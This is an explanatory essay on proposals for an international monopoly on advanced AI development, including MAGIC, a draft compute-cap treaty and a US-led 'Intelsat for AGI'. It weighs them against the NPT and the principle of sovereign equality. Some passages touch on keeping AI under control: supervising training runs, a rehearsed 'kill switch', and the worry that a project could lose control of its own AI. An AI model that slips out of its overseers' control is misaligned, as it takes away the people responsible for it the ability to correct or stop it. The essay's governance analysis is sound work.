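# An international monopoly on advanced AI development: would shared ownership make the rules equal?

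## Three ways to restrict advanced AI, and the objection from equality

Under an international monopoly on advanced AI, only one international body would develop the most capable AI systems. Every state would give up the right to develop them and forbid companies on its territory to do so. Its supporters present the monopoly as an alternative to two simpler ideas, a ban that binds everyone and a treaty that lets a few states continue while the others stop. No such body exists for AI. The closest precedent is a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on it.

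All of these ideas start from the same problem. A company that slows down for safety loses ground to its rivals, and a government that makes its companies slow down loses ground to other countries. According to Semafor's June 2026 news item *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers, both said that year that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down on their own. An international agreement could in principle solve this problem, but it would also have to settle who, if anyone, may continue development and why the other states should accept that decision.

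### What a treaty would restrict

Frontier development means training AI systems that are at least as capable as the best existing ones. In training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until its output improves. Anyone with the finished weights and enough chips can run the model, and copying the weights is no harder than copying any other very large file. A ban on training therefore doesn't cover existing models, which a treaty has to deal with separately.

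Which models count as "the most capable ones that exist" also changes as new ones are built, and an inspector needs a fixed standard. The usual proposal is a compute threshold, a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models.

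Counting calculations is attractive because they take place on physical machines. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, argued in the magazine Asterisk that computing power is probably the choke point for AI, much as enriched uranium and plutonium are for bombs, because outsiders can find and observe the large clusters of servers that training needs. Robichaud added that it is much harder to tell whether a cluster is doing anything dangerous. A threshold also becomes outdated as methods improve, because developers can get the same capability from fewer calculations. Somebody must therefore have the authority to lower the threshold, and that authority is valuable to whoever holds it.

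Other proposals set the limit by what a system can do. They often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work people do, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A capability limit is closer to what people fear, but nobody can predict a system's capabilities before training as confidently as they can calculate the FLOP it will use.

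### The three designs

A universal ban bars every state from the same AI development and exempts no developer. It can cover only superintelligence, or every training run above some number of FLOP.

Under a tiered treaty, some states may continue frontier development and the rest may not. The drafters can name the exempt states, or they can set conditions that any state may try to meet, such as accepting inspectors in its data centres. Conditions look fairer than a list because they give other states a chance to qualify, but how much of a chance depends on the condition. A requirement that only two countries could afford to meet would produce much the same result as naming those two.

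A pooled monopoly bans states and private developers everywhere from developing frontier AI and allows only one international body to do so, as in the 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Member states hold shares in that body, but no state is exempt from the ban in its own right.

People sometimes call such a body a "CERN for AI", which is misleading because CERN's members kept the right to build their own machines. Twelve European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to share the cost of machines that would have strained any one of their budgets. West Germany, one of the twelve, founded a national accelerator laboratory in Hamburg five years later, and no one considered this a breach. A joint AI laboratory on the same terms would add one more developer to those already racing. It would leave every state as free to develop advanced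 AI as before, so no state could complain of unequal treatment, but none would be stopped either. If national projects remain legal, the body is a joint laboratory and not a pooled monopoly, whatever its advocates call it.

### Two classes of state: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The equality objection is that a treaty is unjust, or will not last, because it gives some states rights it denies to others. Diplomats have debated this objection to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for more than half a century.

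Under Article IX of the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons on. All other parties promise not to acquire them and must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the treaty does not require of the five. Nothing a state did after the cut-off could change its class. India exploded a device in 1974, so it could join today only as a state without nuclear weapons. A majority of parties cannot remove the distinction by vote, because any amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

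The states without weapons received two promises in return: access to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI, which commits the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Robichaud notes that Article VI set no timeline, and that the two superpowers were still aiming 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other when the Cold War ended.

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in May 1998 it tested nuclear weapons. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the decision in *Foreign Affairs* under the title "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Singh argued that India's security could rest on disarmament by everyone or on a principle of equal and legitimate security for all, but not on a permanent division between states that may have the bomb and states that may not. The treaty's parties had confirmed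 that division in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely. Some readers will discount the argument because Singh was making the case for a bomb that India had just tested, but the logic holds regardless of who uses it. An unequal permission can be remedied by taking it from those who have it or by extending it to those who lack it. Applied to AI, the first remedy is a universal ban and the second is more or less the situation without a treaty. A pooled monopoly is appealing because it seems to offer a third option, in which no state keeps the permission and the work still continues.

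The NPT's record mostly contradicts the objectors' prediction that unequal treaties fall apart, though the treaty's survival cannot show that its terms are just. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and the treaty has 191 signatories. Of the four nuclear-armed states beyond the original five, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined and then announced its withdrawal.

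But the treaty needed support to hold. Robichaud credits export controls, sanctions and sometimes air strikes, a growing norm against acquiring the bomb, and superpower guarantees to protect allies that gave up nuclear ambitions. The privileged states put great effort into making the inequality bearable or enforcing it. Similar effort might well be needed for AI, and it would have to achieve more. Most countries, as Robichaud observes, see little military or political value in nuclear weapons, whereas AI has civilian uses throughout the economy, so a state that stays out of frontier AI gives up something it would use.

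### Equality before the law, and equality in making it

Singh's complaint appeals to a principle that nearly every state has accepted. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". The Charter also gives five members permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its decisions. The NPT recognises the same five as nuclear-weapon states.

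In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the legal scholar Gerry Simpson examined how international law accommodates both facts. Simpson distinguishes several meanings that lawyers give to equality, two of which matter here. Equality before the law means that courts treat all states alike when states defend the legal rights they have. Legislative equality means that a rule binds a state only if that state consents to it, and that all states count equally when they write rules together.

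A treaty that divides states into two classes can still satisfy equality before the law. A court could apply the NPT impartially by holding the five nuclear-weapon states to their duties and all other states to theirs. Equality before the law is therefore too narrow to capture India's objection, so we also need to ask what each state may build. A pooled monopoly has the opposite weakness, because its prohibition binds every state in the same terms but a few members might control the votes that decide what the body builds and when it stops.

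Legal equality does not cover who holds the machines or who receives the benefits. A state may have a full vote in the body but hold none of the body's machines. If the host state (the one where the data centres are located) seized the chips and the weights, that vote would give it little power. A state might also accept having no machines and a small vote if it could count on a share of the resulting medicines, software and income, which is roughly the trade the NPT offered with civilian nuclear power. States can therefore be equal or unequal in four respects: permission (what they may build), votes (what they decide), custody (what they physically hold) and benefits (what they receive). On paper, the three designs compare as follows.

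| | Universal ban | Tiered treaty | Pooled monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | No state may build | Exempt states may build; the rest may not | No state may build; the body may |
| Votes | Can be equal, on thresholds and inspections | Depends on the text; exempt states can hold a veto, as in the NPT | Depends on the charter; equal or weighted |
| Custody | No new frontier models; existing chips and weights stay where they are unless the treaty removes them | Exempt states hold the frontier machines and weights | The body holds them, on the soil of one or more host states |
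| Benefits | All forgo the gains from new frontier systems | Exempt states first; others get what the treaty promises | Shared by a formula in the charter |

A pooled monopoly is equal by definition only in the permission row. The other entries in its column depend on a charter that has not yet been negotiated. The universal ban also has a flaw, in the custody row, because a country that has the strongest models when the ban begins may keep a lead that others can no longer try to close.

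### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

Of the three designs, the universal ban had the most visible supporters in autumn 2026. On 3 September Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill that followed, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency set rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. It would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through agreements and measures such as export controls.

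Their definition covers systems that match human performance across a wide range of tasks, which is closer to what most people call AGI than to what they call superintelligence. On the day of Sanders's announcement, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as AGI, so the ban could conceivably apply to a model already in use. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

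A British bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September has no better prospects. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills of this kind very rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

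The companies asked for something looser than a pooled monopoly. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's June statement of its plans, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI efforts. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Coordination presupposes several developers, and Altman and Pachocki also warned against a future in which a small number of institutions control most of the capability.

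Weeks later, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). By September, Lehane (2026) was promising in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would press for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. On 30 November, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future* and endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

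Governments discussed the subject at the UN General Assembly in the third week of September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, summarizes the week. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the French and Finnish presidents pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

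Burnham told the Assembly that Britain would use its G20 year to seek common principles and standards, according to the Danish news report *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (B.T., 2026). By the end of November this had become a proposed "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its four parts as human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. Other governments had not yet agreed to it.

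None of these bills, declarations and proposals, as published or reported, would create a single international developer. At most, these governments asked for common rules, which would leave the existing developers in business. Another government may have endorsed a pooled monopoly, but the idea had no visible backing from the US or British government. US consent would be the hardest to do without, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies.

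## The case for pooling: no state may build alone, and all share in one project

The case for a pooled monopoly comes from researchers and campaigners. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argued for it mainly on safety grounds and treated fairness between states as a further attraction. Some proposed rules would require testing a model only after training ends. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this was too late, because a model's abilities might grow quickly during training. They argued that someone must watch each run and be able to abort it, which in their view requires a single facility under constant supervision and a ban on the same work everywhere else.

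Supervision may not require a monopoly, since inspectors with the power to stop a training run could in principle work in five laboratories instead of one. But a monopoly also removes rivals, so the sole developer can pause for years without being overtaken, as long as the ban holds. Hausenloy and colleagues rely on this when they write that the consortium would stop building and wait for new evidence if it could not prove a system safe.

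The proposed consortium would have four features. It would be exclusive, the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would be safety-focused, with a mandate to build powerful systems as safely as possible, however long that takes. It would be secure, with an isolated network, vetted staff and the threat of prison for leaks. Finally, it would be collective, with member states supporting it through a treaty and all sharing the benefits.

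### A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

A monopoly needs a line between the AI that anyone may build and the AI that only the consortium may build. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest two compute thresholds. Training runs at or above the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", would need monitoring, reports and regular audits under the authority of the country where they take place. They give no number for this threshold. Runs at or above the "Horizon Threshold", which they suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP, would be illegal by default outside the consortium. Narrow systems for work such as medical imaging or fraud detection would carry on as before.

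This limit was already strict in 2023. GPT-4, released by OpenAI that March, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates, some twenty times the limit of 10²⁴. The gap was far wider by 2026. Leading developers rarely publish the compute behind their newest models, but it can be roughly estimated from their hardware. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 of these chips in 2024. At 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, such a cluster would reach the limit in about seven hours. Three months of training on it would take roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 300 times the limit, and developers have since built bigger clusters with faster chips. The largest runs of 2026 therefore probably use at least several hundred times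 the limit.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would also affect developers in more countries now than it would have in 2023. Back then, it would have stopped a handful of companies, most of them American, from doing their main work. It would now stop many more, and some of them would lose a position they had only just reached. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024 for anyone to download, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

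Better training methods create pressure to lower the limit further. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) cites computer vision research in which the compute needed to train a model halves every six months. If that pace held for AI in general, a limit meant to hold capability constant would have to fall about a thousandfold in five years, from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the consortium would need to keep lowering its limit. Each cut would outlaw previously legal work, so members would give up more over time than they did when they signed.

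To enforce the limit at home, signatories would order cloud-computing companies to block oversized training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues expected this to need no new monitoring, since cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. That works for a start-up that rents its computers, but less well for Google, which trains models in its own data centres and would have to report its own runs.

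Abroad, members would track advanced chips, perhaps through a shared directory, and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that refuse to sign or that sign and then break the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could assemble enough computing power for a state-of-the-art model, which makes enforcement look feasible. The ban would apply equally to all states, but enforcing it would depend largely on the power of the few countries that design and make the chips and the equipment.

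### What the consortium would build, and who would get it

The consortium would begin with models about as capable as the best existing ones and look for designs that researchers can understand and keep within bounds. It would move slowly to more capable systems only after building a provably safe one that matched existing models. Members would first get narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and one hope is that such tools would lead to a cure for cancer. General-purpose systems would come last, if the consortium judged them safe enough.

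Hausenloy and colleagues concede they have little empirical evidence for the safer designs this plan depends on. They also mention a "safety tax", the capability a developer loses by choosing the safer design. A member state might therefore wait a long time for anything beyond the narrow tools. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth would have to weigh that delay against what its own companies could earn in the meantime.

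Once the consortium has found a new drug or the structure of a protein, it can send the information to one more country at almost no cost, so nobody has to settle who gets how much. General-purpose systems are harder to share because members would have to agree on how to divide the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect these systems to automate a large fraction of the economy's work. They call for an equitable distribution but give no formula. Equal shares for each state would give Luxembourg as much as India, while equal shares for each person would give India about 2,000 times as much. Members that paid for the data centres would probably favour shares in proportion to contributions.

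Safety also limits what the consortium could share. If its researchers found a way to get the same capability from a much smaller model, that would be progress for the consortium, since smaller models may be easier to understand. But somebody outside it could apply the same method to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the consortium to vet its research before passing it to other scientists, including those from signatory countries.

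### The argument from equality

Hausenloy and colleagues present inclusive membership as a main reason for states to join. Countries that would otherwise watch the race from the side could influence where AI goes and receive some of what it produces. Put as a list of premises, the argument from equality is this:

1. Every state is under the same prohibition.
2. Every state may join the one body that does the work.
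3. Every member owns a share of that body.
4. Therefore, no class of privileged developers remains.

Pooling looks attractive compared with the NPT. India objected to the treaty's privileged class, which it could never join, whereas under MAGIC the United States would be in the same class as India. American companies would have to stop training frontier models, and the American government would have to go through the consortium to get one, like any other member. The NPT required nothing comparable of its five nuclear-weapon states, apart from a promise to negotiate on disarmament.

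Hausenloy and colleagues give the most support to the claim that every state is under the same prohibition. They exempt no country, and they expect the United States and a few others to stop first, through national moratoriums that later become the basis of a treaty. States that never sign are the difficulty, because the moratorium is an obligation among members and could not legally bind outsiders without their consent. But outsiders would be unable to buy chips, so in practice they would be under much the same prohibition. In Simpson's terms, this would breach legislative equality in substance, though not formally.

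They write that the founders would need to commit early and credibly to letting all other nations take part. They do not say what a country would have to pay or accept to join, or who would decide that a member had broken the rules and should lose its chips. These details matter because, as with the tiered treaties that set conditions, open membership does little for a country that can't meet the terms.

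The claim that every member owns a share has the least behind it. A shareholder in a company normally has a claim on profits, a vote, and some right to know what the company is doing. MAGIC's members would have a promise of profits without a formula. The paper contains no voting rule, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would appoint the director or who would decide that a system was safe enough to release. (Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a separate design, does fill this gap, with votes in proportion to equity and 52 per cent of them for the United States.)

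On the right to know, Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security may require broad participation in the moratorium but "narrow participation in the most advanced research". The consortium would choose researchers for their expertise, screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and make the group as internationally representative as possible. They think even states without access to the internal research would have strong reasons to join, because those states would gain economically and the world would be safer.

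A supporter of MAGIC could reasonably reply that this would not divide countries into haves and have-nots as nuclear weapons do. The five nuclear-weapon states control their own weapons and can use them for their own ends, whereas a Kenyan and an American researcher inside the consortium would both work for it, and neither could take a model home. If selection is fair, a country with no nationals in the most secret laboratory is no worse off than a shareholder who has never been inside the factory. This reply depends on the staff answering to the consortium and not to their home governments, which members could only be sure of if they had some power over how the consortium is run. The missing voting rule therefore weakens the defence of narrow participation as well.

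Hausenloy and colleagues say that they leave political feasibility aside, which is reasonable in a short paper offering "one positive vision of the future". But the United States and China would each demand terms before closing their own projects, and those terms would determine how votes, shares and access were divided. The argument from equality therefore shows that a monopoly could be equal under conditions that the states with the most to give up have not yet had the chance to accept or reject.

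### How the proposal developed

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, November 2023) turned the prohibition into a draft treaty. It sets a Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and a lower Danger Threshold of 10²¹, above which developers would have to follow safety rules. Every party takes on the same obligations, for military as well as civilian systems. Above the higher threshold, the treaty bans the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI. It would therefore outlaw keeping or running many existing models, including DeepSeek-V3, which people all over the world have downloaded. The draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now train mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a literal reading would exempt most of the calculations that Miotti wanted to limit.

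The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second country ratified it, and any party could leave with six months' notice. Article VI only commits the parties to negotiate in good faith over the shared body, an international agency that would check compliance, study how to control powerful AI and adjust the thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Until the negotiations succeeded, all parties would be bound by the ban but would have no shared project. The NPT made a similar promise in 1968, and states without nuclear weapons are still waiting for the result. MAGIC's members would at least wait on equal terms, since none of them could develop frontier AI in the meantime.

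Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed further powers for MAGIC in a paper first posted in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. They were arguing against the approach companies preferred, in which developers voluntarily promise to test their models for dangerous abilities as the models grow. In the revised version, *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) objects that a company may set such a policy aside if it believes a competitor is taking greater risks. The policy therefore allows the competitive pressure behind the race to override safety commitments.

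As Miotti describes it, MAGIC would set the compute limit for everyone else and update it as methods improve. For training runs between the two thresholds, companies would have to give positive evidence of safety to regulators certified by MAGIC. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a procedure for halting training or withdrawing a model in an emergency, which regulators would rehearse. In one suggested drill, a government would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

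MAGIC would be the only legal developer at the frontier and would also set the limit that defines the frontier. A company with both powers would have a conflict of interest, because each time it lowered the limit it would remove potential competitors. A public body might use the powers better, but its members would have even more reason to care about their votes. Miotti promises democratic oversight and writes that powerful systems could go ahead once MAGIC's researchers and "world leaders" have compelling evidence of safety, but does not say which leaders or how many. The paper's timetable had most of the major AI powers signing a treaty within twelve months of the November 2023 summit.

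*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and others published in 2024, has three phases. Governments would first prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions that keep the restrictions from collapsing, and finally develop what the plan calls transformative AI under human control. A joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would do the most advanced work, and an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor compliance. Giving the two jobs to separate bodies reduces the conflict of interest in the earlier design, as long as the same few governments do not control both.

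The plan's executive summary contains no decision rule for GUARD. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, the host asked why a country like Nigeria would sign if it might grow faster outside the agreement. Miotti answered that superintelligence endangered Nigeria like everyone else, and that GUARD would share its technology with signatories once it had proved the technology safe. The host pointed out that many of the same advances could serve as weapons. Miotti agreed, and said that GUARD might release some results only to the governments of participating countries. On this account, Nigeria would get protection and products. That might be a good bargain, but a customer could get the same one, and an owner would also expect a say in GUARD's decisions. By 2026 Miotti's group ControlAI was asking the British Parliament to ban superintelligence.

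### Monopoly as the option left over

Emery-Xu and colleagues reach the idea of a single body differently, by asking what kinds of agreement could govern a powerful technology with military uses, given what states want and what they have accepted before. They think professional norms and national rules are not enough because the rewards for taking risks are too great. They then consider non-proliferation, verified limits on everyone, and an "International Monopoly". They also warn that one country or company might get so far ahead that it dominates without any agreement.

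They think the most feasible option is non-proliferation, which keeps a technology in the hands of the states that already have it. It protects the position of the strong states whose support it needs, and cheating does less harm, since the tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. They accept that it would divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots" and think this is probably unavoidable, although guaranteeing the have-nots a share of the economic benefits would help. They also worry that the haves would keep competing with each other. The nuclear powers could agree to limit their arsenals because an extra warhead eventually added little to their security. If each improvement in AI keeps bringing a large advantage, the haves will keep taking risks to get it, and excluding everyone else will not be enough.

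Verified limits would bind the strong states too, as a universal ban would. But Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed the arms control treaties signed since 1868 and found no clear case of major powers giving up the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The convention banning biological weapons is not a clear exception, because the major powers that signed it had nuclear weapons and agreed to it without any provisions for verification. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences once such defences began to look workable.

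This test also weakens one of the precedents for MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Companies were already developing substitutes when states agreed the protocol in 1987, and they brought the main replacement refrigerant to market within about four years. A supporter of MAGIC could say that narrow AI can similarly replace advanced AI, but this is much less plausible for military use than for protein research.

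Limits also have to be checkable. Inspectors must discover a violation early enough for other states to stop it before it changes the balance of power, and great powers have rarely let inspectors look closely. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a cap on development could keep rivals almost level. The gain from cheating would then be greatest, because a small secret advance could put one country ahead.

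A monopoly makes inspection simpler. Under a cap, states and companies keep large computing clusters, and inspectors have to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. If only the international body may have such a cluster, any other cluster an inspector finds is a violation, whatever it is used for. The American plan of 1946 for atomic energy rested on a similar claim, that international ownership of dangerous facilities is safer than inspection of nationally owned ones. People in many countries could still write code and analyse data, as long as nobody could produce the finished system without the body's machines.

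To achieve this, the body would have to control something every developer needs. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest controlling the supply and distribution of advanced chips, perhaps while also keeping training methods secret. This goes further than MAGIC's first step of asking cloud companies to block large runs. They also describe a monopoly that would need much less policing. If the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, they might get so far ahead that other great powers saw no point in trying to catch up. That might be stable, but it would not satisfy the argument from equality. The countries left behind would have been outcompeted, without accepting a common prohibition or owning any share of the project.

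Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to know which option would work best for AI. They also worry about who would control a monopoly. Ideally, international agreements would govern the body, all nations would benefit, and its experts would be fairly free of political pressure. They also hope it would lack the physical means to dominate anyone, just as an international scientific agency with a nuclear warhead would have no missile to deliver it. The comparison is weaker for AI, because a model can do harm over an ordinary network.

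Their greater concern is that one state or group of states would capture the body and shut the others out of its benefits. They expect countries in the Global South to hesitate to trust richer ones with so much power. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research group Forethought, says that an international monopoly should make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

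Emery-Xu and colleagues see the most promise in a technical remedy. They note that researchers are exploring whether a training run could be made to start only if several governments all supplied cryptographic keys. They think the United States and China would be more willing to give each other a key to a third party's network than to their own. If each held a key, neither could use the body against the other. A country without a key could still be outvoted or ignored whenever the two agreed.

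## The case for an unequal partnership led by the strongest state

Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of what the United States would accept, but supporters of an unequal partnership start with it. They expect the United States to refuse any project in which it has the same say as everyone else, and think it may well then develop AGI alone. They prefer a shared project on American terms to none, so they would openly give the United States the largest share.

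The philosopher William MacAskill worked out the most detailed version of this proposal for Forethought in January 2026. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces this and related papers, other countries would have real influence over a few decisions, and the United States would run the project day to day. Forethought calls most of the series work in progress and doesn't plan to continue it. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong, but gives them so that others have something concrete to criticise.

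### Nine founders and a higher limit

Five of the nine founding states belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply chipmakers with essential machines, materials and parts. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

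MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later, even though the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan could still buy shares as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization, and might get a discount in return for its factories. China is not a founder either, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to include it, but it could also buy shares, as could other countries and the very largest companies. Companies would receive profits but no votes.

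MacAskill suggests that a few democracies first form a coalition and then negotiate with the United States together. European states also negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat's satellites, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved the run and could check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. MacAskill singles out that ability because it could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress take months. The limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and xAI's 2024 cluster would have needed more than nine months to reach it, so many companies could continue much as they do now. The monopoly would also be incomplete, because a company could legally train a larger model outside the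 project if the project approved.

The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. It would also fund training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place, whereas MAGIC would start with models no more capable than existing ones. MacAskill accepts that larger runs would bring AGI sooner, but he expects the project to get far enough ahead that it could slow down or stop at the most dangerous moments. He thinks even a few months could be very valuable. He expects AI systems to do most AI safety research once they can, so he values extra time after that point more than before it.

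These arrangements would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with interim terms, which Forethought says both sides wanted. The Europeans could hope for better terms later because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and the Americans cared most about the early decisions.

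The same bargain is riskier with AGI. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to make the bargain if its lead is likely to grow. If AGI is as powerful as MacAskill thinks it could be, the other members may have the least bargaining power five years after it arrives.

### Better than which alternatives?

MacAskill puts political feasibility first among the project's requirements, ahead of monopolizing AGI and keeping superintelligence out of any single country's control. He then compares the project with three alternatives.

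Compared with a project run by the US government alone, a shared project would make it harder for one country's leader to use AGI to become a dictator, would seem more legitimate, and would be more likely to include a formal promise to share the benefits. It might also have a longer lead, since several countries would pool their resources. But it would be more bureaucratic, and more people could leak its secrets. MacAskill worries that a slow or incompetent project could fall behind its competitors or lose control of its own AI.

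He doubts his proposal most when he compares it with regulated private companies. A single public project would face less competitive pressure and probably guard its model weights better, but it would also concentrate power and might reduce innovation. He has become more hesitant about the proposal since first drafting it, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to get companies to build AI systems that do what their developers intend.

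A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than the smaller coalition MacAskill proposes, and more likely to include China. He still prefers the coalition because it is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian states and avoids deadlock in the Security Council. He admits that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity.

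MacAskill does not dispute the equality objection, but replies that the realistic alternatives are even less equal. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview, likewise presents the project as safer than an American one, though not necessarily ideal. But all three of his alternatives involve building AGI, so they leave out a universal ban. Anyone who thinks a ban is achievable has no reason to accept the injustice to avoid something worse.

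Feasibility can also be an argument against MacAskill's design. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes that companies keep developing AGI within a framework set by government, and that investors anywhere be free to buy their shares. It argues that this would be more inclusive and more practical than an Intelsat-style project, especially if AGI is close. Governments would have much less to negotiate. But if the American government took over a company, which is the outcome MacAskill most wants to prevent, foreign shareholders would have little protection.

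### Could allies persuade the United States?

MacAskill gives several reasons for the United States to take part. Other countries would share the cost, and he expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Foreign researchers who would hesitate to help one country dominate the world might be more willing to join, and so might some American researchers, particularly under a president they disliked. The project would also get first claim on advanced chips, and manufacturers might promise to sell the best ones only to the project.

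The money is probably the weakest of these. Founders would invest in proportion to their shares, so on a trillion-dollar run the United States, with 52 per cent, would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders $150 billion between them. American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres without foreign governments' help. The chips matter more. Forethought points out that American AI developers depend on TSMC and ASML, whereas the United States needed no ally's technology to build its satellites.

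MacAskill also lists threats that other countries could make if the United States preferred to go alone. They could:

- withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, or supply China instead
- forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects
- close their markets to American AI products
- build a rival AGI, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing
- threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war

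Most of the proposed founders would find these threats hard to carry out. The Netherlands could stop ASML's exports, but ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against the same product. Germany and the Netherlands can't close their markets alone, because the European Union sets trade policy for its members. A ban on working for American projects would do little about researchers who have already settled in California. Taiwan could do the most damage by cutting off chips, but it relies on the United States for its security, and MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group.

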